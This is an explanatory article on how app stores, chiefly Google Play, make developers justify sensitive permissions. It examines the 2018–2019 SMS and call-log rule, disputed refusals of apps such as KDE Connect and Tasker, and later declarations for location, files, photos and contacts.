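# App store reviews that make developers justify sensitive permissions

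## How apps ask for access and why stores began to demand reasons

An app store is an online shop for software, run by a company that decides what may appear there. Google Play serves Android phones, Apple's App Store serves iPhones, and the Chrome Web Store distributes extensions, which are small programs that add features to Google's Chrome browser. All three make some developers explain why their software needs sensitive permissions. A permission is a named right to use a protected resource, such as text messages, location or the pages open in a browser. The developer's stated reason, called a justification, may go to a reviewer, who can reject the software, or to the user, who can deny the access.

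Stores began to demand reasons in response to over-requesting, which means asking for more access than an app's purpose needs. For example, a torch app that asked to read the user's contacts would be over-requesting, because it only needs to switch on the phone's light. *Reducing Permission Requests in Mobile Apps* (Peddinti, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2019), a paper by Google staff, cites a 2014 Guardian article criticising Android torch apps over privacy, and a 2013 settlement between the US Federal Trade Commission and a torch-app developer it had accused of deceiving consumers.

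### From the manifest to the prompt

On Android, a request starts in the manifest, the file that lists the permissions an app may use. The torch app's manifest would contain a line naming `READ_CONTACTS`. Without that line, the app cannot read the address book, because the operating system checks for the permission when the app requests the data.

Whether an app must ask the user for a permission depends on the risk. Google's *Permissions on Android* distinguishes install-time permissions, which the system grants automatically when the user installs the app, from runtime permissions, which cover private data such as location and contacts. An app has to request a runtime permission while it is running, and Android then shows a prompt to allow or deny it. The developer cannot change the prompt's wording but can show their own screen first, so a torch app might display a friendly note about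 sharing the app with friends before the standard question appears. *SCOPE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the system forces that note to be accurate.

An app must get through the store before it can ask users for permissions. A developer who uploads an app with certain high-risk permissions to Google Play must complete a declaration form explaining and justifying the use of each one. Google publishes the release only after it approves the declaration and finds that the app complies with its other policies.

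Store review of sensitive permissions came later than the permission system. Felt, Ha and colleagues wrote in *Android Permissions* in 2012 that Google did not review or restrict Android apps. Users saw a list of permissions at installation and could either accept them all or cancel.

### Unused and unnecessary permissions

The torch app could have one of two problems. Its contacts permission may be unused, meaning that the manifest lists it but the code never reads the contacts. Or the code may read the address book so that the user can send a friend a link to the app. The permission is then used but still unnecessary, because Android has a contact picker, a system screen that gives the app only the contact the user selects. The picker is a narrower alternative because it provides the same feature with less access.

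Software can find unused permissions fairly reliably. It works out from an app's code which protected functions the app calls, looks up the permission each call requires, and flags any permission that the manifest declares but no call needs. The hard part is building the look-up table. When Felt, Chin and colleagues built such a tool for *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Google's documentation gave permission requirements for 78 functions, but their own testing found 1,259 functions that required permissions. They ran the tool on 940 apps and found unused permissions in about a third. When they checked 40 of the apps by hand, 3 of the tool's 42 warnings were false.

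Many apps still declare permissions that their code does not use. *Many a Little Makes a Mickle* (Liao and Xing, 2026) analysed 9,875 Android apps with at least 10 million downloads each and flagged 1,952 of them, just under 20%, for this. Some 40% of the surplus permissions gave access to personal data such as messages and files. The study's look-up table also had gaps, and hand checks confirmed 77% of a sample of 30 flagged apps. That would put the true share nearer 15%, before counting any cases the tool missed. The two studies used different tools and different kinds of app, so the fall from a third to a fifth does not show a trend.

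Such a subtraction cannot identify unnecessary permissions. A dialling app may read the address book with the same call as the torch app, but in the dialling app the call serves the purpose for which people installed it. Peddinti and colleagues note that necessity is also technically hard to judge from code, because running an app exercises only some of its functions and reading its code misses anything it downloads later. Even a perfect analysis of the code would not show whether a permission is necessary, because that depends on what the app is for.

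Researchers who want to count unnecessary permissions therefore need a separate account of what each app is for. *(Mis-)Informed Consent* (2026), a study of 50 apps, compares each app's permissions with the minimum its claimed core functionality requires. It counts an app as over-permissioned only if more than one dangerous permission is unrelated to that functionality, a margin meant to spare apps with a legitimate secondary feature. A torch app would pass if access to contacts were its only unrelated dangerous permission. Careful people could disagree about where to draw the line.

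A justification is meant to explain why an app needs access, and a store can require it to match what the developer has already said in public. Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information* allows sensitive permissions only for current features that the app's store listing promotes. If a torch app's developer asks for contacts "so that users can invite friends", a reviewer can check whether the listing promotes that feature and ask why the contact picker would not be enough.

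### Why developers ask for too much

Apps probably ask for permissions more often to support features than out of greed for data. In *Stuck in the Permissions With You*, Tahaei, Abu-Salma and Rashid (2023) interviewed 19 app developers about how they chose permissions and surveyed 309 smartphone users in the UK. The developers all named features as their main reason for adding a permission. The next reason was libraries, which are ready-made components that show maps, serve advertisements or measure usage. An app needs the permissions required by every library it includes. One developer, after Google Play warned him or her about surplus permissions, recalled thinking "I have never put these permissions inside the app" before tracing them to a library.

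A torch app most likely asks for contacts because its developer added an advertising library to earn money from a free app, and the library requires that access. Peddinti and colleagues also list analytics, personalisation, testing and unused library functions as causes of such requests. They note that inexperienced developers may not realise they can leave out some of the permissions a library requests.

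Many unneeded requests also come from habit. Several of the developers whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed reused components from earlier projects or pasted in code from the internet, permissions included. Some could not tell similar permissions apart, such as precise and approximate location, so they declared all of them to keep the app from crashing. They rarely removed a permission later. Felt and colleagues had found signs of the same habits in finished apps twelve years earlier: permissions left over from testing, permissions copied from wrong advice on message boards, and permissions for work that another app was doing. Of the apps that requested camera access unnecessarily, 81% only opened the phone's own camera app, which an app can do without permission.

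AI coding tools also write apps that request unnecessary permissions. Liao and Xing had three language models released in 2025 and the coding tool Cursor write Android apps from 30 plain descriptions. Each produced between 46 and 59 instances of careless data handling, including unnecessary permissions. When the prompt included written guidelines, the count fell to zero.

Some apps also request permissions they don't need yet because their developers expect to use them later, according to earlier work cited in *Quantifying Permission-Creep in the Google Play Store* (Taylor and Martinovic, 2016). Android once encouraged this, because an app that added permissions in an update lost its automatic updates, and a developer could avoid that by asking for everything at the start.

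Felt and colleagues argued that most surplus permissions were requested innocently, since more than half of the apps with any had only one, and a developer out to grab data would ask for more. That reasoning works for unused permissions but tells us little about deliberate collection, because an app that copies the address book to a server is using its permission, so a tool that looks for unused ones will pass it. The interviews probably miss deliberate collection too, since few data thieves are likely to be among 19 volunteers describing their own conduct.

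Having to explain what each permission is for may help a developer discover one the app has inherited by accident. Liao and Xing recommend that developers write such a justification for every declared permission before release, whether or not a store requires it. But a developer who wants the data will write something plausible, and only a reviewer who checks the explanation can catch this.

### Why the prompt was not enough

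Early evidence suggested that few users could be relied on to check permissions themselves. In a 2012 study by Felt and colleagues, 17% of participants paid attention to permissions while installing an app, and 3% of the 308 online survey respondents answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Android 6.0 later replaced the permission list shown at installation with prompts during use, which the Android Open Source Project says made permissions easier to understand and more secure.

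Asking users for permission at runtime helped less than one might hope. Taylor and Martinovic cite an experiment in which 40.4% of users kept accepting intrusive and unnecessary runtime requests. Tahaei and colleagues found that 43.7% of the users they surveyed had granted permissions because they thought the app would not work otherwise, and 18.4% had done so to dismiss the screen. Only 19.2% of participants in *PrivacyAssist* (2026), a test of a privacy-warning tool, regularly checked what their apps could access.

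Most users in the UK survey rejected the suggestion that they do not care, and 87% agreed that granting or refusing permissions was their own responsibility. But the explanations they rely on are often missing or incomplete. Wang and colleagues recorded 1,031 permission requests in 600 popular apps from the Chinese market. Developers gave no explanation for 15% of the requests, and 28% of the explanations they did give were incomplete, mostly because they left out access by third-party libraries. One navigation app truthfully said that it used location to plan routes and find nearby vehicles, but an advertising library inside it also read the location. Users could not discover this from the prompt. Wang and colleagues also cite research in which users were 12% more likely to grant a permission when they saw a reason for it, so a reason that nobody checks can persuade users even when it is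 misleading.

Android groups related permissions to spare people repeated prompts. Once a user has approved one permission in a group, the app can add others from that group without a prompt. For example, if a user lets a torch app read contacts, a later update can let it alter them too. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, confirmed this on phones running Android 16. They also examined the version histories of 2.2 million apps and found that 17% had at some point added a permission from a group they already used. Apps that many antivirus engines flag as malicious did this more often than others.

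A store has several advantages over a user. It can refuse publication, which protects everyone, including people who tap "allow" without reading. It sees thousands of torch apps, so it can question one that asks for contacts when hardly any of the others do. Google's experiment with warning developers instead of refusing them relied on this kind of comparison. A store can also require a narrower alternative, while a user can only allow or deny the request. For apps built for Android 17 or later, Google permits the full contacts permission only where the contact picker cannot support the app's core functionality, meaning the main purpose without which the app would be broken or unusable, and the developer must submit a declaration to show this. Google Play used this kind of power on a large scale in its SMS and call-log rule of 2018–2019.

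### Four measures of a review

A store can use that power badly. Judging whether it has requires four measures: requests removed, wrong approvals, wrong refusals, and the burden on developers and reviewers.

The number of permission requests removed is the easiest measure to count, but also the easiest to misread. Google reported that it kept 1.3 million apps from getting excessive or unnecessary access to sensitive data in 2024, and over 255,000 in 2025. Developers might have asked for less, the review might have become laxer, or Google might have counted differently, and we can't tell which from the totals alone. The result also depends on whether one counts apps or permissions. An app that drops one permission out of five is a success by the first count but only a modest one by the second. A store's rule deserves credit only for removals that would not have happened anyway. Taylor and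 Martinovic found that in 2015 and 2016, 7.9% of updated apps dropped at least one permission in an average quarter, while 13.2% added some.

A wrong approval grants access that the app did not need or goes on to misuse. A reviewer might accept the torch developer's story about inviting friends, only for the app to sell the address book, or might allow the full permission when the picker would have been enough. These errors are hard to spot during a review because a convincing false justification looks just like a true one. Finding them requires later inspection of what the app does, as with the navigation app and its advertising library.

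A wrong refusal denies an app access it needs. Suppose the torch app is really a safety app that flashes the light and texts an emergency contact when its user falls, but the reviewer mistakes it for an ordinary torch and refuses the access. Some developers will appeal, but others will delete the feature, and the store will count the request as removed. The first measure can therefore improve because the third got worse, so a count of removals means little without evidence of what the apps lost.

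Reviews also burden honest developers, including those whose apps eventually pass. The developers whom Tahaei and colleagues interviewed were most frustrated by app store rejections, largely because these came only after they had built the app, submitted it and waited. One had to remove an analytics library from an iPhone app because Apple objected to the advertising component it depended on. Stores have work to do too. Google says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. A machine can do most of that work, but deciding whether a torch app needs access to the address book means reading the developer's explanation and comparing it with the app. Each permission added to the declaration form creates more of this reading.

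## Google Play's SMS and call-log rule of 2018–2019

In October 2018 Google told Android developers to stop reading users' text messages and call logs, or to explain in writing why their apps needed them. An app with the SMS permission can read every text on the phone, including login codes, notices from the bank and private conversations. A call log shows who the user has been talking to. Such an app could also contact premium numbers that charge the user's phone bill, according to MacSurfer's *Google Play starts manually whitelisting SMS and phone apps*, the text of an Ars Technica article from January 2019.

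Android offered these permissions so that people could choose their own dialler or messaging app. By 2018 developers were also using them for many other purposes, such as budgeting, call recording and finding lost phones. If Google wrongly refused an app these permissions, people would lose a feature they already used.

### Ninety days to remove or explain

The rule came out of Google's review of how much data outside developers could get from people's Google accounts and Android phones. *Project Strobe*, a post with the review's first results, also disclosed a bug in Google's social network, Google+, that had potentially affected up to 500,000 accounts. The post argued for the new rule in one line, saying that people who give an app access to their text messages have certain uses in mind.

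Bankhead (2018), a product director at Google Play, stated the rule in its strictest form on 8 October. Only the app a user had chosen as the default for calls or texts could access the call log or messages. Google would begin enforcing the rule after 90 days, in early January 2019.

Google emailed the developers whose apps used these permissions and told them to either remove the permissions or file a declaration form and wait for a review. On 14 January, Bankhead (2019) reported in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes* that tens of thousands of developers had done one or the other. Over the following weeks, Google would remove apps that still requested the permissions if their developers had not filed a form. Developers who had filed had until 9 March to get approval or remove the permissions. Those whose apps were removed in the meantime could get the same extension by filing late.

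Even developers with a weak case had reason to file a form, because filing gave them two more months. The number of forms therefore would not have shown how many developers believed their apps needed the access.

When a developer uploaded an app, Google's system checked its permissions and flagged any request for access to texts or call logs. A person then reviewed the developer's form. In the version of the form that Google later described, the developer selects the app's core functionality from a list of supported uses, supplies a video of the app, gives the reviewers a test login if they need one, and confirms that the details are accurate. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026), an academic survey, puts the documentation at six pages.

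Reviews can take several weeks, and Google holds the update until they finish. If an app is missing a declaration, Google also blocks every other change to it, even a new store description. A forgotten test version is enough to trigger the block.

### Who may still read messages and call logs

Under the rule, an app must be registered as the phone's default for texts, calls or voice assistance before it asks the user for SMS or call-log permissions, and it must stop using them as soon as the user switches to another default. An app that cannot serve as a default may not declare these permissions in its manifest.

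An app's default status gives a reviewer firmer evidence than a developer's description of itself. The operating system records which app is the default, and choosing one takes more thought than tapping "allow". But default status doesn't permit every use of the data. For instance, Google lets a default dialler list the people you call most first, but forbids it to use one person's data to influence what another person sees.

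Written reasons matter most for the exceptions. Google describes these as temporary and grants one only if the permission enables the app's core functionality and no other method exists at present. XDA Developers' *Google's restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* lists the uses that Google would consider at the start:

- caller identification and spam blocking
- companion apps for other devices, such as smartwatches
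- transfer of texts or calls between devices
- financial transactions by text
- services that route calls through an intermediary number

Google's own announcement also mentioned voicemail and backup. By mid-January the list included budget apps, task automation and company device management, as MacSurfer shows.

Some of the exceptions in Google's later table are narrow. An app that sends alerts in an emergency, such as a safety torch that texts a relative after a fall, gets permission to send texts but not to read them. An app that filters fraudulent texts qualifies only if it has a track record of protecting users, which Google looks for in analyst reports and benchmark tests. A new app therefore cannot qualify, even if its filter is better and its developer explains it well.

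Google also published a list of uses it would refuse. Some look like plain data collection, such as personality profiling, market research and any use that leads to the sale of the data. Others are features people might want, such as call recording, finding a family member's phone, predictive keyboards and translating texts in an app that is not the default. Google refuses these uses on the grounds that a safer alternative exists or that the use does not justify the risk of exposing the data.

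The alternatives leave the sensitive step to the user or the default app. The SMS Retriever API lets an app pick up its own verification code automatically without permission to read the inbox. To send a text, the app can fill in the message and open the user's messaging app, where the user decides whether to send it. For calls, the app can supply the number, and the user places the call from the ordinary dialler.

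### Five criteria and three apps

In January 2019 Bankhead listed five things that reviewers consider but did not say how much weight each one gets. The table applies them to a budget tracker that reads bank texts, an app that logs users in with a texted code, and a call recorder that reads the call log. Google did not publish worked answers, so every row except the last is a reconstruction.

| Criterion | Budget tracker | Login by texted code | Call recorder |
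|---|---|---|---|
| Would an average user understand why this type of app needs full access? | Yes, if the tracker's main selling point is that it logs spending automatically | No: it needs one text, not the whole inbox | Perhaps not: recording a call does not obviously require a history of all calls |
| Benefit to the user | No need to type in each purchase | No need to type in a code | Each recording carries the right phone number |
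| Importance to core functionality | High: without the texts there is nothing to track | Low: the user can type the code | Disputed: the app still records, but without labels |
| Risk if every app with this use had access | High: the inbox also holds login codes and private messages | Very high: a great many apps have a login | High: a list of contacts sits beside recordings of their calls |
| Narrower alternative | None on Google's list | SMS Retriever API, or typing the code | None on Google's list |
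| Google's decision | Eligible for an exception | Refused | Refused |

Refusing the login app full SMS access is easy to justify. The app needs only one message, and Google has a way to deliver it without exposing the others, so full access adds risk and almost no benefit.

The budget tracker and the call recorder are harder to tell apart, because both would put sensitive data at risk and Google names no alternative for either. The most likely difference is how much each app depends on the permission. XDA Developers' *Google will remove unapproved apps that use call log/SMS permissions* reports that call recorders such as ACR used the call log to match each recording to a phone number. A recorder can still record without the log, so Google could treat the labels as a secondary feature, though the developer could answer that fifty unlabelled recordings are close to useless. Google may also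 have objected to call recording itself, since its current policy separately forbids apps to record calls through Android's accessibility functions, which exist to help people with disabilities.

Reviewers could easily have refused the budget tracker this permission if its developer had described it as a household budget planner in which users type in their spending and can optionally import bank texts. The code and the risk would be the same, but reviewers could refuse the permission because the app would work without it. Core functionality depends on what the developer chooses to promote, so a developer can change it by rewriting the app's description.

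The risk criterion applies to every app with the same use, so a developer cannot meet it by being trustworthy. This is hard on an honest maker of call recorders, but a store has reason to judge apps this way. If it lets one budget tracker read bank texts, it will struggle to refuse the next, whose maker may sell the data.

### What the 98% fall measures

Google reported on 15 April 2019 that the number of apps with access to SMS and call-log data had fallen by more than 98% (Samat, 2019, *Improving the update process with your feedback*). Smith (2019), in *Update on Project Strobe*, repeated the figure at the end of May. In February 2020, Ahn (2020), in *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019*, gave it as 98% and added that the remaining 2% were apps that required the data for their core function.

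The 98% figure is a fall in the number of apps. None of the three posts gives the number before or after, or the date Google began counting. If Google counted from its October 2018 announcement, the fall took about six months at most, since Samat already had the figure in April 2019. The 2026 survey describes a 98% reduction "within a year", but it cites the figure rather than measuring the reduction again.

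The ordinary turnover that Taylor and Martinovic measured is far too slow to explain a change of that size, so even without a baseline, it is safe to conclude that the rule removed most of this access from Google Play.

The 98% figure does not measure how much of that access had been unnecessary, because it counts every app that gave up access equally. *Update from Google Play* (2019), a notice from the app-building service Appery.io, told customers to switch off SMS and call-log permissions that their apps had enabled but did not use. An app that followed this advice lost nothing. A login app that moved to the SMS Retriever API gave up an unnecessary permission and kept its feature. But a phone-security app that gave up texted commands for finding a lost phone lost a feature its customers wanted.

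Google's descriptions of what apps gave up do not quite agree. Samat acknowledged that the rule would end some features "that many users found valuable", but wrote two sentences later that the vast majority of apps had switched to an alternative or cut "minor functionality". Smith mentioned only the alternatives and the minor functionality. In 2020, Ahn wrote about developers who had partnered with Google to update their apps, but did not mention lost features.

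Ahn's description of the remaining 2% is also less informative than it sounds, because these apps had passed Google's review, which existed to decide which apps required the data. Google published no check for wrong approvals or refusals alongside the figure.

Counting apps also gives an app with few users as much weight as a messaging app on a hundred million phones. *Analysis of Longitudinal Changes in Privacy Behavior of Android Applications* (Yu, Agarwal and Hong, 2021) found that 64.6% of 1.9 million Google Play apps had fewer than 5,000 downloads. So the number of people whose texts at least one app could read may have fallen by much less than 98%.

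#### Threat, alternatives or reasons

The threat of removal, the narrower alternatives and the demand for a written reason all pushed developers at the same time. Google applied them to every developer on the same schedule, so no group faced only one of them. Google's experiment with warning developers instead of refusing them also overlapped with the period of the rule.

The threat of removal probably caused most of the change. It was enough by itself to make developers drop permissions they did not use. The alternatives to these permissions would have mattered most to login and sharing apps, which could comply with little inconvenience to their users. The requirement to give written reasons directly affected only developers who wanted to keep the access, since the others could remove the permission without explanation. The prospect of a long form and a slow review may have deterred some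 developers from applying to keep it.

Counts of the forms filed, approved and refused would help to separate these effects. The closest figure Google gave was Bankhead's "tens of thousands", which combines developers who filed a form with those who resubmitted their apps to comply.

#### Independent counts

Outside researchers have data from the right years, but it can't test the 98% figure in its current form. Yu and colleagues stopped collecting data on 7 February 2019, a month before the final deadline. They examined the manifests of 65,858 updated apps and reported notable trends only for the two location permissions. They sorted the apps by the time between their oldest and newest versions, not by calendar date, so a sudden drop in the winter of 2018–2019 would be hard to see.

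*A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps* (2025) covers 5,028 apps from 2019 to 2023. No SMS permission was among the most requested in any of those years, which is consistent with Google's account. But the data begin after the announcement, and the researchers kept only apps that were still on Google Play when they checked. A zero in the study's tables also seems to mean only that a permission was not among the most common, so it doesn't show that no apps requested it. For example, the listed number of harmless apps with camera access drops from 526 in 2022 to zero in 2023. Testing Google's account independently would require manifests of the same apps from before October 2018 and after March 2019, including apps that Google removed.

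#### Beyond the count

The rule applies only to apps distributed through Google Play. Phone makers can still preinstall apps with these permissions, and users can install others from elsewhere. Some malicious apps turned to other permissions to get the same kind of data. Google's current policy forbids developers to derive text-message or call-log data by any other means, whether a different permission or an outside source. The count of apps with SMS and call-log permissions would not include apps that broke this ban.

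### Refusals and form letters

Apps that did many things had particular trouble with the core-functionality test. Google refused the permissions to both Tasker and EasyJoin, for example. Tasker lets people automate their phones, so a user might set it to text a partner on leaving work. It is meant to do almost anything, so no single feature is central. EasyJoin shares files, links and notifications between devices, and its paid version could also send texts and manage phone calls from another device.

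XDA Developers reproduced the two refusals, which open with the same wording. In both, Google told the developer that a feature was allowed in general but unnecessary for the app's core functionality. Tasker's reviewer added that the same features had been impossible to verify. Neither letter explained how Google had decided what the app's core functionality was. The developer of ACR Call Recorder also reported a refusal.

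A developer in this position could move the text-message feature into a separate app, where it would be the core feature. XDA Developers objected that this meant a lot of work with no guarantee of approval. A separate app has a privacy advantage, since only people who want the feature would install an app that can read their texts. But users of a combined app could already refuse the permission when Android asked for it, so the split mostly benefits people who tap "allow" without thinking.

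Google also changed the list of exceptions while developers were trying to comply with the rule. It first refused to exempt Tasker. An update to *Tasker to lose SMS and call functionality in January 2019* (Maring, 2018) notes that Google had added task automation to the exceptions by 19 November 2018. In early January 2019, Tasker's developer announced that Google had approved the app.

Cerberus, a phone-security app, let users find a lost phone by texting it a command, which worked even without an internet connection. Google refused its request for an exception in November 2018. According to Android Police (2019), the developer found in January that the request form now explicitly prohibited this use. The developer removed the text commands, alerts, call backups and the option to open the app by dialling a code. Google allowed an exception for backup throughout, but only for apps whose purpose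 was backup.

Bankhead presented the additions as a response to feedback, and a store should be able to change its list of permitted uses when it learns of one it had not foreseen. But developers had 90 days to redesign their apps around a list that might change the following week. Android Police also suspected that Tasker had got its exception partly because of public attention, and reported that Google had refused smaller apps that fitted the permitted categories. A complaint thread on Google's issue tracker had more than 620 comments by early January.

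#### Two versions of the same app

The clearest evidence of a wrong refusal comes from KDE Connect, a free app that links an Android phone to a desktop computer and lets the user read and answer texts there. Google's exceptions expressly covered this use. Fella (2019), in *KDE Connect got removed from Google Play*, wrote that the team had applied for an exception months earlier and heard nothing until recently, when Google refused without an explanation or a chance to talk to a person. Google removed the app on 19 March 2019. Slashdot reported that the maintainer, Albert Vaca Cintora, said an internal error had stopped him from uploading a version without the text feature. That version went up soon afterwards.

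OMG! Ubuntu (2019) suggested that KDE Connect had failed review because texting is one of its many features and users switch it on only if they want it. That makes it hard to argue that the app is broken without texting. Oddly for a privacy rule, making a sensitive feature optional weakened the case for the permission, even though it is good practice.

Another developer had already got the same feature approved. Vaca (2019), in *KDE Connect listing on the Play Store*, forwarded a letter from Artyom Zorin, whose company had built Zorin Connect from KDE Connect. Zorin had met the same obstacle a week before and had learned from Google's reviewers that they wanted a video showing how the app obtained the permissions and what it did with them, with a statement that the feature was part of the core functionality. He also advised ticking the category for synchronising texts between devices.

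The KDE developers recorded a video, and on 21 March Vaca reported that Google had approved the app. OMG! Ubuntu confirmed that the full version was back in the store. The app's need for text access was the same as it had been two days earlier, but the developers had presented it differently. The removal had also drawn public complaints by then, so the video may not have been the only reason for the approval. Still, the case suggests that reviewers were judging the submission at least as much as the software, which favours developers who know what a good submission looks like, possibly including dishonest ones.

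After watching the video, the team noticed that some of the app's plugins had "silly permissions" and changed them, according to a later message in the same thread. This is a single anecdote, but it supports the hope that having to explain permissions helps developers notice when they have requested too many.

#### Google's replies

In April 2019, Samat acknowledged common complaints from developers that the form's descriptions of permitted uses were unclear, that decisions and appeals took too long, and that no human seemed to be involved. Samat replied that people already reviewed every sensitive decision. He said Google would write more detailed refusals that explained the reason, how to fix the app and how to appeal, and would hire more staff to speed up appeals.

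Developers and Google may both have been right about automation, since a person can read a form and then send a standard letter that looks to the recipient like a machine's decision. Some mistakes do look automatic, though. On 6 February 2019 Google Play stopped offering an app from the device-management company Miradore, which had removed the app's SMS permission in November. In *Issue with Android Client Not Available from Google Play* (2019), the company guessed that an older version of the app had caused the check to go wrong. Miradore had the problem fixed that morning.

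No figure exists for how often the reviewers were wrong. Samat wrote that more than 99% of suspension decisions were correct, but he was referring to whole developer accounts blocked for serious, repeated violations, not to refusals of SMS or call-log access. An appeal rate would not measure the reviewers' errors either, since not every developer appeals.

People who depended on a refused feature could sometimes get it outside Google Play. The full version of KDE Connect, for example, remained available throughout on F-Droid, a store for open-source apps. In *New Google Play policy cuts both ways*, Kaspersky advised readers who could not find an app on Google Play to look for its developer's official website rather than trust the first download site they found. This advice protects careful users, but Google's store review does not cover apps downloaded this way.

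### Phone-call verification loses its exception in 2027

Google still revises the exceptions to the rule. From 27 January 2027, an app may no longer read the call log to verify an account by phone call. In this method, a service calls the user's phone, and the app checks the log for the calling number to confirm that the call arrived. The permission lets the app read the whole call history, although it needs to check only one call.

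The exception for phone-call verification had always seemed inconsistent with the refusal of login by texted code, since both use broad access to find one item. Google treated them differently because it had a narrower alternative for texts. It now names two replacements for phone-call verification: the Digital Credentials API, which developers can use directly or through a verification provider, and the SMS Retriever API. Google allows exceptions only when no alternative exists, so a developer whose reason was acceptable in 2026 will have to rebuild the feature. In its notice, Google promised developers at least 30 days to comply with that round of changes.

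## Google Play's later declarations for location, files and contacts

Google's declaration form first covered text messages and call logs. Google extended it to background location in 2020, and later to all the files on a phone and to photos and videos. From January 2027 it will also cover contacts and precise location. Over the same years, Google has built more alternatives that give apps narrower access, so developers increasingly have to explain why a particular alternative, such as a picker, is not enough.

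### Background location

An app uses background location when it checks where the phone is after the user has closed the app or switched to another. A family-safety app needs this to tell a parent that a child has left school. A supermarket's app can list the nearest branches without it, because the customer has the app open.

Google found that many apps with background location could have worked as well by checking location only while on screen. Vitaldevara (2020), a product director at Google Play, reported this in *Safer and More Transparent Access to User Location* and announced that developers would need approval to use background location. Reviewers would ask whether the feature clearly benefited users, whether users would expect the access, whether the feature was important to the app's main purpose, and whether it could work without background location. These questions resemble the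 five SMS criteria but leave out the risk of giving every similar app the same access.

Google prepared developers better for this rule than for the SMS rule. Vitaldevara gave three examples: apps that sent emergency alerts or let users continuously share their location with friends had a strong case for access, while a store finder did not. Developers could describe their use to Google before the rule took effect and expect a reply in about two weeks. Google also postponed its original deadlines of August and November 2020. In *Tips for getting your app approved for background location access*, Vitaldevara (2020) set the new deadline at 18 January 2021, or 29 March for apps first published before 16 April 2020. Those older apps had 13 months from the first announcement, compared with 90 days under the SMS rule.

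On the form, the developer states the app's main purpose, describes one feature that needs background location, and explains why the feature would not work without it. The developer also links to a video, ideally no longer than 30 seconds. According to Google's *Understanding location in the background permissions*, the video must show the feature running in the background, Android's permission prompt, and a notice the app displays before the prompt. The notice must contain the word "location", make clear that access continues when the app is not in use, and name every feature that relies on it.

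Google rejects a form that describes more than one feature, but its approval covers the whole app. Google gives the example of a family app that uses background location both to alert parents and to advertise nearby offers. It advises the developer to declare the alerts, because it considers safety a significant benefit and offers a minimal one. The reviewer can still see the offers, since the video has to show the notice, but the decision depends on the alerts. Judging one feature keeps the review short, and the app would need the permission for the alerts anyway. However, a developer with one good reason can also use the same data for something Google would not have approved by itself.

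The main narrower alternative to background location is foreground location, which works only while the app is on screen. Google also lets some apps keep using location after the user switches to another app, to finish a task the user started, such as following a route, but the access must end when the task does. Google thinks foreground location is usually enough for features such as local news, turn-by-turn directions and showing customers an approaching delivery.

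### Files, photos and videos

Android 11 added the All files access permission, which lets an app manage files well beyond its own storage space. Google's *Use of All files access (MANAGE_EXTERNAL_STORAGE) permission* allows it for file management, backup, antivirus, document management, search, encryption and moving data to a new phone, if that is the app's core functionality. The developer submits the same general form as for SMS, with a demonstration video.

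Apps can use two narrower alternatives to All files access. The MediaStore API gives an app access to media files such as photos and videos. The Storage Access Framework is Android's own file chooser, in which the user selects a file or folder for the app to use. Google refuses All files access to apps that only handle media or files the user picks. The developer of a document manager has to explain why the file chooser is not enough.

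The exception rule for files is less strict than the one for text messages, which allows an exception only if no other method exists. For files, Google may also grant an exception if an alternative exists but would have a "substantially detrimental impact" on critical features. Reviewers therefore have to judge developers' claims that an alternative would work too poorly.

Google announced its policy on photos and videos next, in October 2023, and began prompting developers to file forms on 18 September 2024. From 22 January 2025, it blocked updates from developers who had not filed, unless they had asked for an extension to 28 May. Google (2025) said in a blog post that April that broad access is now for apps such as galleries and photo managers. Other apps should use a photo picker, which gives them only the images the user selects. According to Google's *Understanding restricted permissions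 with minimum scope alternatives*, Android's picker can be installed on phones running versions as old as Android 4.4 if they support Google Play services. Developers can therefore rarely object that customers' phones are too old for it.

Developers complete the photo declaration by giving written reasons, and Google's guidance on it does not mention a video. The form is therefore quick to complete, but also easy to complete without thinking. Kajabi, which supplies branded apps to people who sell online courses, gave these sellers a sentence to paste into the form, stating that their own customers can "upload photos and media content within the application". The sentence does not explain why the picker would be insufficient, even though the picker lets people choose photos to upload. A seller who pastes it in is vouching for a permission that somebody else put in the app, and probably learns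 nothing about whether the app needs it.

The developers of Tor Browser, which hides its users' identity online, treated the same demand as a design decision. Tor Project's *Photo and Video permissions declaration for Tor Browser for Android* lists removing the permissions and switching to a picker as options alongside filing the form. The developers could change the code, which a Kajabi customer presumably cannot. Requiring a written justification can lead people to drop surplus permissions only if the form reaches someone who can remove them.

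Google also requires declarations for less familiar kinds of access. Developers must submit one if their app needs to see every other app on the phone, since that list might reveal where the owner banks or that they are looking for a date. An app can instead check only for particular apps by name, which is narrower access. Developers must also submit a declaration and a demonstration video if their app uses Android's accessibility functions but is not a disability tool. Google forbids apps that plan and carry out actions autonomously from using these functions, whatever the developer's reason.

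### Contacts and precise location from January 2027

On 15 April 2026 Google announced that a contact picker and a location button would become the normal way for apps to get contacts and precise location. Manuel (2026) explained in *Boosting user privacy and business protection with updated Play policies* that developers who want broader access must file a declaration showing why these tools are not enough. Google first planned to enforce both policies from 28 October 2026, and some of its help pages still give that date, but its *Policy Deadlines* now gives 27 January 2027.

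#### Contacts

The contact picker limits both which contacts an app receives and which details it gets about them. A torch app that invites friends by text could request only phone numbers and receive only the number the user picks. If that app is built for Android 17 or later, its developer must use the picker or another narrow tool, such as Android's sharing menu, and delete the `READ_CONTACTS` line from the manifest.

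A developer who wants to keep that line must say which features need the permission, choosing from eleven kinds of use and a box for "Other", and explain why the picker is not sufficient. Google tells developers to prepare an explanation "from a technical standpoint", and does not accept having already built their own contact picker as a reason to keep full access.

The eleven uses include choosing a contact to invite or to share a file with, though Google says an app typically should not have the permission for that. A developer who answers honestly may therefore give the reviewer grounds for refusal, and a dishonest one has a reason to select a different use. The second question guards against this a little, because a reviewer can test whether a picker can deliver a feature, whereas an app's purpose depends partly on how its developer describes it.

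Some features don't work with a picker, which shares only the contacts the user chooses. A spam blocker has to recognise all the owner's friends when they call, and a backup app has to save the whole contact list. Google also accepts personal assistants that use AI to find the right person when the user says "call them".

Friend matching is more debatable. A social app compares the user's address book with its list of members, often on the company's own server, to show which friends have already joined. Google lists this among the features that typically need full access. With the picker, users would have to guess which friends to check. But the comparison exposes the details of people who have never installed the app, and only the phone's owner sees the permission prompt. Google forbids developers to publish or disclose private contact details without the contacts' permission, but a company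 can still collect the whole address book for matching.

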